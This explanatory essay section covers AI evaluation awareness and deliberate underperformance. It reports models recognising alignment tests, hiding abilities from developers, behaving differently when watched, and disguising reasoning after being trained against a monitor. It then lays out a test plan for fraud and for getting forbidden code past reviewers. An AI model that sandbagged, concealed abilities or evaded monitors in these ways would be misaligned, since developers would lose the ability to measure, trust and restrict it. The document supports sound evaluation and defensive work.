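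Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes it harder to determine whether such suspicion changes the model's behaviour, because an evaluator comparing cases with and without it would have only about 40 in every 1,000 without it. The finding does not itself show that the model behaved differently.

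There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues in which leading models did this, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason to think any company's model is safe, deliberate underperformance on ability tests is the failure that matters most.

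Concealment is less of a concern when testing for fraud than when testing for deception of developers. A model that performs badly whenever someone asks it to manipulate people will also perform badly for a fraudster, at least until the fraudster retrains it. But if a model has the goal of deceiving its developers, it has a strong incentive to hide its ability until they stop looking for it.

Evaluators have several partial remedies, none of which settles the matter:

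- **Train a copy to succeed.** If a small amount of training produces a large jump in the score, the model probably had the ability already.
- **Compare related scores.** A model that improves at everything except the one ability that would get it restricted deserves suspicion.
- **Vary the signs of a test.** Evaluators can run the same task with and without hints that someone is watching. A difference is strong evidence of concealment, but the absence of one is weak evidence against it, since the model may suspect a test in both versions.
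- **Read the model's reasoning.** This works only while the model reasons openly. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that when developers train a model against a monitor of its reasoning, it learns to disguise the reasoning and carries on misbehaving.

The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The chapter on manipulation has no section of that name, although the problem applies there too.

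### A test plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is close to a threshold for fraud or for deceiving the developer's staff. The plan tests both the component skills and the whole task, because component tests can miss an unexpected route, and a model may fail the whole task until shortly before it becomes dangerous. All figures are illustrative.

| | Fraud | Deceiving staff |
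|---|---|---|
| Component tests, on every update | Finding out what a stranger wants; keeping a story straight for 500 messages; getting someone to part with money in one conversation | Working out what reviewers can check; planting a false belief; answering sceptical questions consistently |
| Whole task, before every major release | Befriending volunteers for four weeks and getting them to put £5 of a £20 payment into a fake investment | Getting a harmless but forbidden change past the company's code reviewers |
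| Consent | Volunteers know that a contact may try to deceive them, and get the money back | Reviewers agree to unannounced tests over three months |
| Comparison | Paid human persuaders under the same rules | The previous model |

For fraud, suppose the component tests suggest that the model can find out what 90% of people want, keep 60% of them talking for four weeks, avoid a noticeable contradiction with 80%, and get money from 30%. If these steps are independent and all necessary, the model should succeed with

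0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 13%

of the volunteers, or about 26 out of 200. A large departure from this prediction is informative in either direction. If 50 people pay, the model is making up for its weaknesses or has found another route, and the component tests are missing something. If only four pay, it may lack an ability that nobody tested, the instructions may be poor, or it may be holding back.

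Suppose the developer has set the alert threshold at 16%, which allows for progress before the next test and for ability that the testers missed. To allow for measurement error too, the developer acts if the upper end of the margin of error passes 16%, even if the estimate does not. With 26 successes among 200 volunteers, the upper end is about 18%, which triggers the alert. With the same 13% success rate among 800 volunteers, it is about 15%, which does not. The developer therefore has a reason to run larger trials, whereas it would have a reason to run small ones if the rule required proof of danger.

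The staff test needs a stricter rule because one success could be enough to cause severe harm. Even if the model fails in all 60 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). A model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent opportunities in real use. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts, more than any group of reviewers would tolerate. The company should therefore require a second, independent approval for sensitive changes whatever the test shows.

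The developer commits to these responses before testing begins:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A component score rises by more than measurement error can explain | Repeat the whole task early |
| The upper end of the fraud result passes 16% | Hold the release until a full assessment is complete |
| The model does much better on the whole task than the components predict | Find the route it used and add a test for it |
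| The model does much worse than the components predict | Train a copy to succeed and test it again |
| One forbidden change gets past the reviewers | Withdraw the model's permission to submit code, and find out why the reviewers approved it |
| The model behaves differently when it sees hints of a test | Stop treating its low scores as evidence of safety, and apply the safeguards meant for a model above the threshold |

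The last response will be the hardest for a company to accept, because it could mean restricting a model that has failed every dangerous task in the plan. But if the company relied only on the scores, a capable model that was good at recognising tests could be left without the restrictions meant for it.
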